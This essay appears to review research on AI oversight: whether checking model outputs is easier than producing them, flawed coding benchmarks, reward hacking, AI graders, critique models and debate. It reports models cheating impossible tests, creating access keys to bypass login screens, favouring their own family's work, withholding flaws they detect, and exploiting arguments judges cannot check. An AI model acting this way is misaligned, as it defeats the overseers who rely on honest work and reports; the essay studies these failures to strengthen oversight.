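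Several people also objected that the important properties of a chair are easy to check, because anyone can sit on it. Wentworth agreed that many properties are like this and that people can safely delegate work on those. He worries that a single property can be hard to check and necessary for survival, and the absence of strategic deception is one of his candidates. If even one such property goes unchecked, checking the others doesn't make the system safe. The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show that deception will be hard to detect in practice.

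Some of Wentworth's examples have nothing to check an answer against. He says he couldn't write down a test for which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, even with unlimited computing power. In another example, 100 people each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. The product fails, and none of them can tell whether their own part caused the failure. A third commenter listed technologies, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, that people recognised as mistakes only after building and selling them, sometimes for decades.

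Software has better tools for checking answers, but someone still has to state what the program should do. Sun, Barrett and Koyejo argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* that no finite set of tests can separate correct code from code that is merely plausible. They recommend machine-checked proofs that a program meets an explicit formal specification. Wentworth complains that writing the specification often takes as much work as writing the program, even for someone who knows exactly what they want.

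*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble at this stage. Most studies that find checking easier compare producing an answer with judging it against a given standard. Writing the standard is also production, and the typical error is leaving something out. Reviewers tend to miss omissions because there is nothing on the page to notice. Suppose the evaluator from the first example received ten tests for the program that finds the largest sum, each with the right expected answer. Every test would look fine, and the evaluator might not notice that none used a list of only negative numbers.

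### Sixty attempts to get past a careful reviewer

Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of flaws. An AI system produces 60 versions of a piece of work, each with a different flaw, and whether the reviewer catches one flaw has no bearing on whether they catch another. The chance that at least one flawed version gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$$

On average, three of the 60 get through. The chance that at least one gets through passes 50% by the 14th version. To keep that chance below 5% across all 60, the reviewer could miss no more than about one flaw in 1,170.

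A reviewer this good would be a strong example of checking typical work with little effort. But if the system makes many attempts, the work that passes can be exactly the work the reviewer misjudges. Christiano's suggestion of sending bad work back has the same problem, since each request to try again gives the system another attempt.

Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| Situation | Chance that at least one flawed version gets through |
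|---|---|
| One reviewer, independent misses | 95% |
| Two reviewers who miss different flaws independently | 14% |
| Two reviewers who miss exactly the same flaws | 95% |
| One reviewer, and all 60 versions have the same flaw | 5% |
| One reviewer, whose miss rate halves after each catch | 10% |
| One reviewer, who stops using the system after the first catch | 5% |

A second reviewer can make up for the first one's weaknesses only if it doesn't share them. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models a group of checkers with a shared blind spot, a set of false claims that none of them will flag. Adding checkers from the same group catches more errors outside the blind spot but none inside it.

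If every version contains the same flaw, the reviewer either catches all 60 or misses all 60. The chance of any miss drops to 5%, but if the reviewer does miss the flaw, all 60 versions get through. The average number of misses is still three.

Learning from caught flaws helps the reviewer most. If the reviewer distrusts the system and stops using it after catching one flaw, a flawed version can get through only if the first flawed version does. This is probably the best defence of Christiano's standard, and it works because the reviewer treats a caught flaw as evidence about the system and its other work. But developers who train on the reviewer's verdicts usually penalise the output, keep the model and ask for more.

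Training can then remove the flaws that the reviewer notices, as in the earlier worked example, so the reviewer can end up missing far more than 5% of the flaws that remain. But if a model can easily produce sound work, training won't push it toward flawed work unless the flaw makes the work look better.

### How large is the gap in AI models?

Researchers have measured the difference between how well AI models produce answers and how well they check them, called the generation-verification gap. In The Generative AI Paradox (2023), West and colleagues argued that models could match or beat people at producing text and images while doing worse than people on questions about such material. This early result suggested that models might be better at producing answers than checking them, but it compared models with people, so it doesn't show which of the two a model does better.

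More recent work finds that models are usually better at checking answers than producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences that stated them. All eight learned to tell whether a stated answer was correct before they could reliably give the answer themselves. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never did for the smallest Phi-4 model. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to give the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

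Models can also learn to produce a new answer without learning to reject the old one. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, as when a country gets a new president. The models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one when asked to check it. They now accepted two contradictory answers, because nothing in the training data indicated that the old one was wrong.

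OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar gap on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The researchers asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which differ greatly in how much people write about them. With little coverage, the models could neither recall nor check the answer. With more coverage they could check it but not recall it, and with the most they could do both. The models never fully reached that last stage on lottery numbers.

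These results support the claim that checking typical work is easier than producing it, at least for recalling facts. They are weaker evidence about evaluators who face a more capable system, because the same model produced and checked the answers. The difficulty of checking also depends on which wrong answers the checker sees. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it's much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London", and training on approval would favour plausible errors like "London".

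Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing it, even on typical work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites a study in which models were better at writing test oracles (rules for what a program should output) than at telling which ones were correct. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* cautions that spotting some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer.

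The most relevant measurements come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which varied the ability of the producer and the checker separately. Each of 15 models, ranging from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, checked solutions from all 15. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, and all had known answers, which the checkers didn't see.

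As the producers got stronger, the same checkers rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of correct ones. This counts against the idea that a less capable evaluator can keep up with a more capable producer, since the evaluator's record on weaker systems will overstate how well it can judge stronger ones.

People can end up accepting fewer wrong answers from a stronger model even if its mistakes are harder to catch, as long as it makes few enough of them. Suppose a weak model gets 60% of its answers wrong and the evaluator accepts a fifth of those, so 12% of all its answers are accepted mistakes. If a stronger model gets 10% wrong and the evaluator accepts half of those, only 5% of its answers are accepted mistakes.

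Using a better checker helped less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also fairly consistently better at checking them. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a certain threshold. When the producer was strong, GPT-4o sometimes improved the results no more than a 7-billion-parameter checker did, because neither filtered out many of the mistakes. Zhou and colleagues also mention a method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) that combines several weak checkers to approach the performance of a strong one. As with the two reviewers, this should work best when the checkers make different mistakes.

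All the checkers here were AI models, most of them much weaker than the systems of late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to people. The producers had not been trained to win these checkers' approval. Their mistakes became harder to catch simply because the producers were better at the task.

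## Does replacing human raters with tests, outcomes or AI graders remove the problem?

The argument depends on rewards coming from human ratings, but much current training uses other sources. Models can earn rewards by passing tests, making forecasts that come true, reasoning in sound steps or satisfying an AI grader. Because nobody has to judge each output, a model could in principle keep improving after its work became too hard for people to judge.

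Human ratings remain in use. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, that it still engages workers to choose between outputs, among other tasks. The substitutes also depend on people, who write the tests, decide which outcomes count and set the graders' standards.

### Tests and proof checkers

To set a verifiable reward for the largest-sum task, developers would run the model's code on lists with known answers and give it 1 if every result matched and 0 otherwise. Helpful comments would not affect the reward. Code that returned zero for lists of negative numbers would get 0, as long as the tests included such a list.

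A proof checker such as Lean covers every case, not just the ones somebody thought of. Most software has only tests, and OpenAI's audits of two popular coding benchmarks found many faulty tests.

The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from the histories of open-source projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and its change must pass hidden tests that came with the original fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 have none.

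Most of these faults made the tests reject correct work. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions crashed. Another task came from a fix for three separate bugs. Its description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Engineers judged 249 tasks (34%) broken, while AI agents working with a researcher counted 200. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

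A test that rejects correct work is a different problem from an evaluator who accepts wrong work, but it can also train a model to do the wrong thing. If only programs with the right function name pass, training rewards guessing the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and the software version that introduced it. The problem description hadn't explicitly asked for the parameter, so the model had probably seen the project's release notes in training.

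Tests that check too little are closer to the original argument, because an incomplete fix can pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks (about 69). On a benchmark, such a test only inflates a score, but as a training reward it would make incomplete fixes more likely. The audits don't show how often this happens in training, since developers may check their private training tasks more carefully than public benchmarks are checked.

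### Passing the check without doing the task

Models can also reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

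One way to measure the tendency is to set coding tasks that no honest program can pass, and count how often the model tries to cheat the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, reproduces Anthropic's figures for several models:

| Model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat | Reduction |
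|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 32.5 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 7.5 points |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with only about 40 trials per model, so the smaller differences may be noise. The instruction made a large difference to Opus 4.7, which suggests that much of its cheating didn't come from an inability to tell cheating from honest work. But instructions don't reliably prevent cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, also reports that on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of cases with a neutral prompt and 31.6% when told not to.

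In training, models try to cheat far more often than they earn a reward by cheating. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as a classifier to find training episodes in which a model looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward this way in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20–28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

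The rate of rewarded cheating stayed roughly stable during Mythos 5.1's training, which is some evidence against the worry that training will inevitably find and amplify any exploit. However, the measure counts only cheating that Opus 4.8 detects. It covers stolen answers but not honest-looking programs that pass because the tests are weak, such as a program with the negative-number bug.

Anthropic had more trouble with tasks in which models operate a computer. Some environments showed a login screen without giving the model a password, and training rewarded models for getting past the screen. The models guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys. Anthropic audited these environments and found that around half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. It removed those from future training runs until it could improve them.

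Anthropic had tested new environments for such flaws before using them, but the older models it tested with couldn't find some of the hacks. It also hadn't rechecked older environments after improving its tests. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with AI checkers, whose record on weaker producers overstated how well they would do on stronger ones. As a remedy, Anthropic describes giving weaker models much more computing power and better instructions for finding flaws. It reports that they then find more of the hacks that later models would discover.

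Reward hacking may also affect how models behave outside the tasks where they learned it, which a later section discusses. Models also increasingly reason about how their work will be scored. Mythos 5.1 did this in most of its longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, even though the prompts didn't mention a grader, and the rate hardly rose during training. Anthropic thinks most of these cases don't involve gaming the grader, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes only modest effects on behaviour. Still, when hidden tests require details that the prompt leaves out, thinking about the grader helps models pass them.

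### Rewards from real events

Developers could avoid writing tests by waiting to see what happens. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model to forecast events such as political decisions and corporate actions. The model read news published before a cutoff date and gave a probability $p$ that an event would happen. Its reward was

$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

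where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A confident forecast of 90% scores about −0.11 when it comes true and −2.30 when it doesn't. If the real chance is 70%, a model that always says 90% averages −0.76, while one that says 70% averages −0.61. Sounding more certain than the evidence allows therefore lowers the reward, whereas a human evaluator might find it persuasive.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 such questions, then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered the model's Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The starting score was poor, though, since answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The researchers all work for Lightning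 Rod Labs and cite its website as the source of their data generation, so an independent replication would be useful.

A different AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than a person, decided from later news whether each forecast event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so the trained model couldn't persuade it, which is an advantage over an evaluator who reads the model's argument. Consistent errors in the news coverage or in Gemini's reading of it could still affect the reward, and the trained model would then learn to predict those errors. The researchers also discarded events they couldn't resolve with high confidence, which leaves out many of the questions where people disagree about what happened.

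The events took days to weeks to resolve, but the researchers avoided the wait by training on events that had already happened. They used only events from after the model's original training data ended, and hid the later news from it. This works because the events didn't depend on the forecasts. If a model proposes a new business plan or research programme, no historical record shows how it would turn out. Someone has to carry it out, and even then they don't see what a rival plan would have achieved.

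The *RLHS* proposal shortens the wait by simulating an answer's consequences before evaluators rate it. The rating then depends on the simulation, so if the simulation leaves out a harm that appears only after several years, evaluators won't see that harm.

Waiting for outcomes to reveal a mistake is worst when the mistake can't be undone. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has often recovered from bad collective judgements through further experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but they could still run experiments safely, and the Michelson-Morley experiment and special relativity led them to abandon the idea. By contrast, an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI system, which might cause harm before they could correct the assessment.

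Ruling out a small risk takes many trials. To be 95% confident from outcomes alone that each use of a system has less than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, developers would need 299 uses without one. If the chance were in fact 1%, they would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster during those uses. Developers can use outcomes to train a model to make better forecasts or write software that crashes less often, but they need some other basis for deciding whether to risk a disaster they can't reverse.

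### Judging each step

It is also hard to tell from an outcome which parts of the reasoning were sound. Turtel and colleagues' model produced four lines of reasoning for each event, and training reinforced every part of those whose forecasts scored above the average of the four, including any bad arguments.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on human labels for about 800,000 individual steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. It picked out correct solutions better than a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. Judging a single step can be much easier than judging a whole solution, so labelling steps might extend what evaluators can supervise.

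Suppose a solution has 30 steps and contains one mistake. A checker accepts a wrong step 10% of the time and rejects a correct one 2% of the time. The flawed solution passes every check about 6% of the time, while a fully correct one passes about 55% of the time. Correct solutions therefore pass about ten times as often, so training on the checker's judgments would favor them. But if the checker always misses a certain kind of mistake, solutions with that mistake pass about as often as correct ones.

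Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and it fails when people can't follow the steps. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labels with an automatic estimate. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step scores well if those attempts often reach the right answer. But this requires a known answer, which step-by-step supervision might have made unnecessary. More recent checkers use tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MATH-VF, which translates informal reasoning into formal statements that other AI agents check one by one.

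Grading each step suits mathematics because a chain of valid steps proves its conclusion. But a research report can mislead by leaving out a failed experiment even if every statement in it is true, and grading each step would miss this. Rewarding written steps also trains the model to write steps that graders approve of, which may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

### AI graders and written principles

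When no test exists, a language model can grade the output. Anthropic introduced an influential version of this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). People wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to criticise and revise its own answers. An AI model then chose which of two answers better followed the principles, and the developers fitted a reward model to those choices. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. The AI replaced human evaluators only for harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

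Newer graders often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular task. AI graders can apply a rubric to far more outputs than people could read, so they help with volume. They help with difficulty only if they can recognise a right answer. People also have to choose the criteria, and a grader using a rubric that didn't mention negative numbers might miss the bug in the largest-sum program.

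You et al. identify two kinds of evidence that a grader can lack if it reads only the text it is given. The first is the state of the world outside the text. In Lang et al.'s example, neither an AI grader nor a person can tell from the log alone whether the agent hid a failed installation. The second is knowledge the grader doesn't have, such as whether a drug dose matches current prescribing information. A grader that relies on its existing knowledge may also mark down a valid approach for being new.

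Graders that gather their own evidence can fix some of this. They can run the program, inspect the files or look up the prescribing information before grading. You et al. compared five such graders on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. They caution that these benchmarks mainly measure agreement with preferences, and call for dedicated tests of how reliably graders find and use evidence.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives a rough comparison between AI graders and expert engineers. The AI investigator agents could run tests and examine the code, and a researcher made the final judgement on each task. Even so, this AI-assisted review identified tests that check too little as the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. If the engineers were right in most of the disputed cases, the AI-assisted review was weakest at spotting the fault that lets wrong answers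 pass.

As with the two reviewers in the previous section, the value of extra graders depends on how alike their mistakes are. If $n$ graders are equally noisy and the correlation between any two graders' errors is $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the noise as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent graders would. Ten graders with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than two.

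AI graders are likely to share errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite shared weights, training data and training methods as reasons. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as they became more capable. If this trend continues, a grader may become less useful as a check on another model even as it becomes more accurate.

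An AI grader may also favour related models for simpler reasons. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first of its models to do so since Opus 4.7. Developers can hide the author's name, but that wouldn't remove a preference for familiar reasoning. Using graders from several companies should help, though perhaps not as much if they learned from similar text.

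### Which tasks still depend on human judgement?

The limits of human judgment largely stop mattering when an automatic check is hard to fool and measures what people want. Proving a precisely stated theorem and winning a game with fixed rules both meet this condition, and forecasting clear events over a few weeks comes close. A model could become far better than any person at these tasks without a human rater rewarding a convincing mistake.

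In most software, and in tasks where models operate computers, the bottleneck moves to the people who write the tests and build the environments. This is often an improvement. An evaluator might spend ten minutes on a single verdict, while developers can use the same test thousands of times, so it makes sense to have several engineers check it. If they find a flaw later, they can fix it and train again. Until then, the flaw affects every training run that uses the test, and stronger models may be the first to find it. The people checking the tests therefore have to keep up with the models, even if they no longer check the models' answers.

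AI graders can take over fuzzy tasks that people judge well but don't have time for, such as checking whether thousands of replies are polite. Developers can compare a sample of the grades with careful human verdicts and correct the grader where it goes wrong. On fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, developers have no reliable verdicts to compare the grades with.

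## How far can AI assistance extend human judgement?

An AI assistant can help a human evaluator reach a better verdict, whereas an AI grader replaces the evaluator. The assistant might point out a possible bug, find the relevant passage in a long document or argue against another model's answer. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they hope the help will improve as the models being judged improve. For RLHF to work on tasks where evaluators alone can't rank right answers above convincing wrong ones, they would have to be able to do so with an assistant's help.

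Experiments have found that AI assistance improves human judgement, mostly where evaluators lacked time or information. There is much less evidence that it helps evaluators who couldn't judge the work even with all the relevant facts.

### How can anyone test the help?

If people can't judge a task, it is hard to tell whether an assistant has improved their verdicts. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way round this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the results at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, while still letting researchers measure how well they did.

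In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic. They used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge, and questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes for each reading question, although the story would ordinarily take 15–30 minutes to read. They could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

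| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

Help from the model closed more than half of the gap between individual participants and experts. Participants also did better with the model than the model did alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation between questions, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the reading questions, they asked for quotations that they could look up in the story.

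The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth participant from each group who had scored far above the others without help, since sandwiching needs people who are worse than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, but nobody could give them that feedback on a task beyond human judgement.

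The participants were also often sure of wrong answers. Their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. These were most of the vote's 22 mistakes, so confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers needed rechecking.

Sandwiching works only where trustworthy experts exist. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended another test that doesn't need them. Researchers take a real request and plant a flaw in a model's response to it. They randomly assign evaluators to see either the original or the flawed version, with or without an assistant, and count how often each group finds the flaw. The researchers already know where the flaw is, and making a response worse is usually easier than making it right.

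The hard part is planting realistic flaws. People may plant ones that are too easy to find. Leike warned that if a model plants them, an assistant might recognise text that a model was asked to sabotage, which wouldn't help it find ordinary mistakes. The method also can't test for flaws that nobody would think to plant, such as the unnoticed ones that worry Wentworth.

### Critiques

The simplest AI assistant reads an answer and lists its flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to do this for summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, and showed some of them eight model-written critiques. The people who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't.

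Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted and tried to make hard to detect. Evaluators found 27% of these flaws without AI help and 45% with it, still less than half. The people who planted the flaws also checked the evaluators' other complaints, and considered 73% of them valid without help and 71% with it. The extra complaints that evaluators made with help therefore weren't mostly spurious, although many concerned minor errors.

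Saunders and colleagues found that more capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. If that continued, assistance could keep up with the models it was checking. They saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, since the results on artificial tasks were less clear. They had also trained their models to imitate human examples, and didn't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which pushes answers towards mistakes that evaluators miss.

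Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of a program and explains what might be wrong with them. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then compared critiques of the programs they had altered. Knowing what the bug was made their comparisons more consistent. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

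CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the group that helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues thought that the reviewers fell behind mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some programming libraries or because the bugs were hard. More patient or more specialised reviewers might have done better.

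For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers contributed mainly by deleting complaints about trivial or imaginary bugs, which CriticGPT made far more often than people did. They could do this only because they could still tell real bugs from imaginary ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one evaluator had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without a critique, a second person gave answers rated flawless a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only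 answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a bad critique. But it suggests that people had approved answers with serious faults, and that many could recognise the faults once a model pointed them out.

### When do false alarms matter?

In the earlier worked example, evaluators approved 90% of correct answers and 95% of convincing wrong ones. Suppose they now get a critic that raises a false alarm on 10% of correct answers, and they reject everything it flags. Their approval rate for correct answers falls to 81%. Their approval rate for convincing wrong answers falls below that if the critic catches more than about 15% of them. A mediocre critic with many false alarms could therefore be enough to make training favour correct answers.

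If the critic never notices a certain kind of mistake, however, approval of answers with that mistake stays at 95% while approval of correct answers drops to 81%. The gap in favour of the mistake grows from five points to fourteen, so training would push harder towards it than without the critic. McAleese and colleagues similarly worry that critics may remove some human biases but add new consistent ones that make RLHF worse. They didn't know how many false alarms would be best for training, because finding out would mean repeating the whole process at several settings.

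### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't report

A critic can also fail to mention a flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to identify flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws to a person. The same network learned both tasks, so any knowledge it used to judge an answer should also have been available for the critique. They found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques, and found no clear evidence that this gap shrank as models got larger.

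This can happen without any intent to hide flaws. People can also sense that an argument is wrong before they can say why, and explaining a flaw is harder than giving a yes or no. But the effect on an evaluator who relies on critiques is the same, since they approve an answer that the assistant could have told them was flawed.

Developers could also show the evaluator the model's yes-or-no judgement, but the evaluator would then have to accept or reject it without a reason they could check, which is close to using an AI grader. Critiques are useful for oversight because people can verify them, but people have no such check on knowledge that a model can't or doesn't put into a critique.

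### Recursive reward modelling

Some critiques are themselves too hard to check. Recursive reward modelling deals with this by giving people help with judging the help. Leike explains it as a series of levels, with a model that writes a whole code base as his example:

1. People can reliably judge level-one tasks alone. Checking one bug report is such a task if the report names a line and an input that makes it fail. Developers can therefore use ordinary RLHF to train a model that writes good bug reports.
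2. People can't reliably judge level-two tasks alone, but they can with an assistant trained on level one. A programmer who couldn't find the bugs in a code base might be able to judge it with a good bug-finder.
3. Level-three tasks need an assistant trained on level two. If showing that a bug exists takes a complicated test, the programmer may not know whether the test is right, so they need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test.

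In principle, developers can repeat this for as many levels as they need, as long as the assistants don't depend on each other in a circle. People still give the final verdict at each level, while machines do more of the work of investigating what is being judged.

Leike pointed out that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant, because it does work that people can't evaluate directly. For example, if an AI bug-finder reports nothing, the code may have no bugs or the bug-finder may have missed them. Confirming the bugs it does report doesn't show that it found them all.

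Developers also need to know which level a task belongs to. If they train a model with a level-two assistant on a level-four task, their verdicts will be unreliable and they won't realise it. Leike warned that the model might be better than they are at telling the levels apart, and might learn to behave well only on tasks where the supervision works. He said he didn't know how to solve this, but he thought that reaching level two would already get developers very far, so the idea's usefulness doesn't depend entirely on a long chain.

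The critiques of code are the first step in such a chain. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know when a second step would be appropriate or whether critiques can support one effectively.

### Debate

A single assistant can mislead an evaluator without anyone objecting. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns making short statements, and that a human judge pick the winner. Training rewards each system for winning. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would make honesty the best strategy.

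The main argument in "AI safety via debate" comes from complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can settle problems in NP, such as satisfiability. With two perfectly skilled debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

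A game shows why debate can help a judge so much. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the first player can force a win in a game of 20 moves, with 30 options at each move. The judge can't check all of the roughly $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ ways to play, but the debaters can play the game once, with the one who says yes making the first player's moves. If the first player can force a win, an honest debater who knows how will win whatever the opponent does, and the judge only needs to see the final position. The debaters choose which tiny part of the problem the judge looks at, and each has a reason to choose a part that shows the other is wrong.

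The theorem does not show whether trained models will play this well or whether people will judge the last step correctly. Researchers have mostly tested debate on reading questions, including questions from QuALITY, and have found conflicting results.

In two 2022 experiments, Parrish and colleagues gave people limited time with a passage and showed some of them written arguments for two competing answers. Neither one round of arguments nor a second round of counterarguments made people more accurate. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), had human debaters argue in front of judges who saw only the arguments and short quotations from the passage. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is right half the time. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*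 (2024), used AI debaters.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People, in written arguments | People with limited time to read the passage | About the same with or without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People who hadn't read the passage | 84%, against 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People who hadn't read the passage | 88%, against 60% without debate |
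| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models that hadn't read the passage | 76%, against 48% without debate |

The designs differ in several ways, so no single change explains the improvement. The judges in the two successful experiments couldn't look at the passage, so a debate could tell them more that they didn't already know. They also saw quotations from the passage, which judges can rely on, when the quotations are true, even if both debaters are trying to persuade them. Bowman and colleagues' participants had found quotations useful for the same reason. Judges became more accurate as Khan and colleagues' debaters became more persuasive, so in this setting persuasive skill did more to help judges find the truth than to mislead them.

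Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all these tasks when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading tasks where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, such as mathematics.

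I think the most important limit on the debate results is that the judges could have understood the stories if they had read them, so a debate only had to give them the relevant parts. A mathematician who couldn't follow a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would have a different problem, because they would already have the full text. McAleese and colleagues similarly describe questions about short science fiction stories that the judges haven't read as a toy setting, valuable for early research but no substitute for realistic tasks.

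### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when both debaters are highly skilled. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the claim is false but can't tell which step fails. If they challenge a step at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the step is sound and the judge sees them lose the exchange. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The judge can't just reject long arguments, because some true claims need them.

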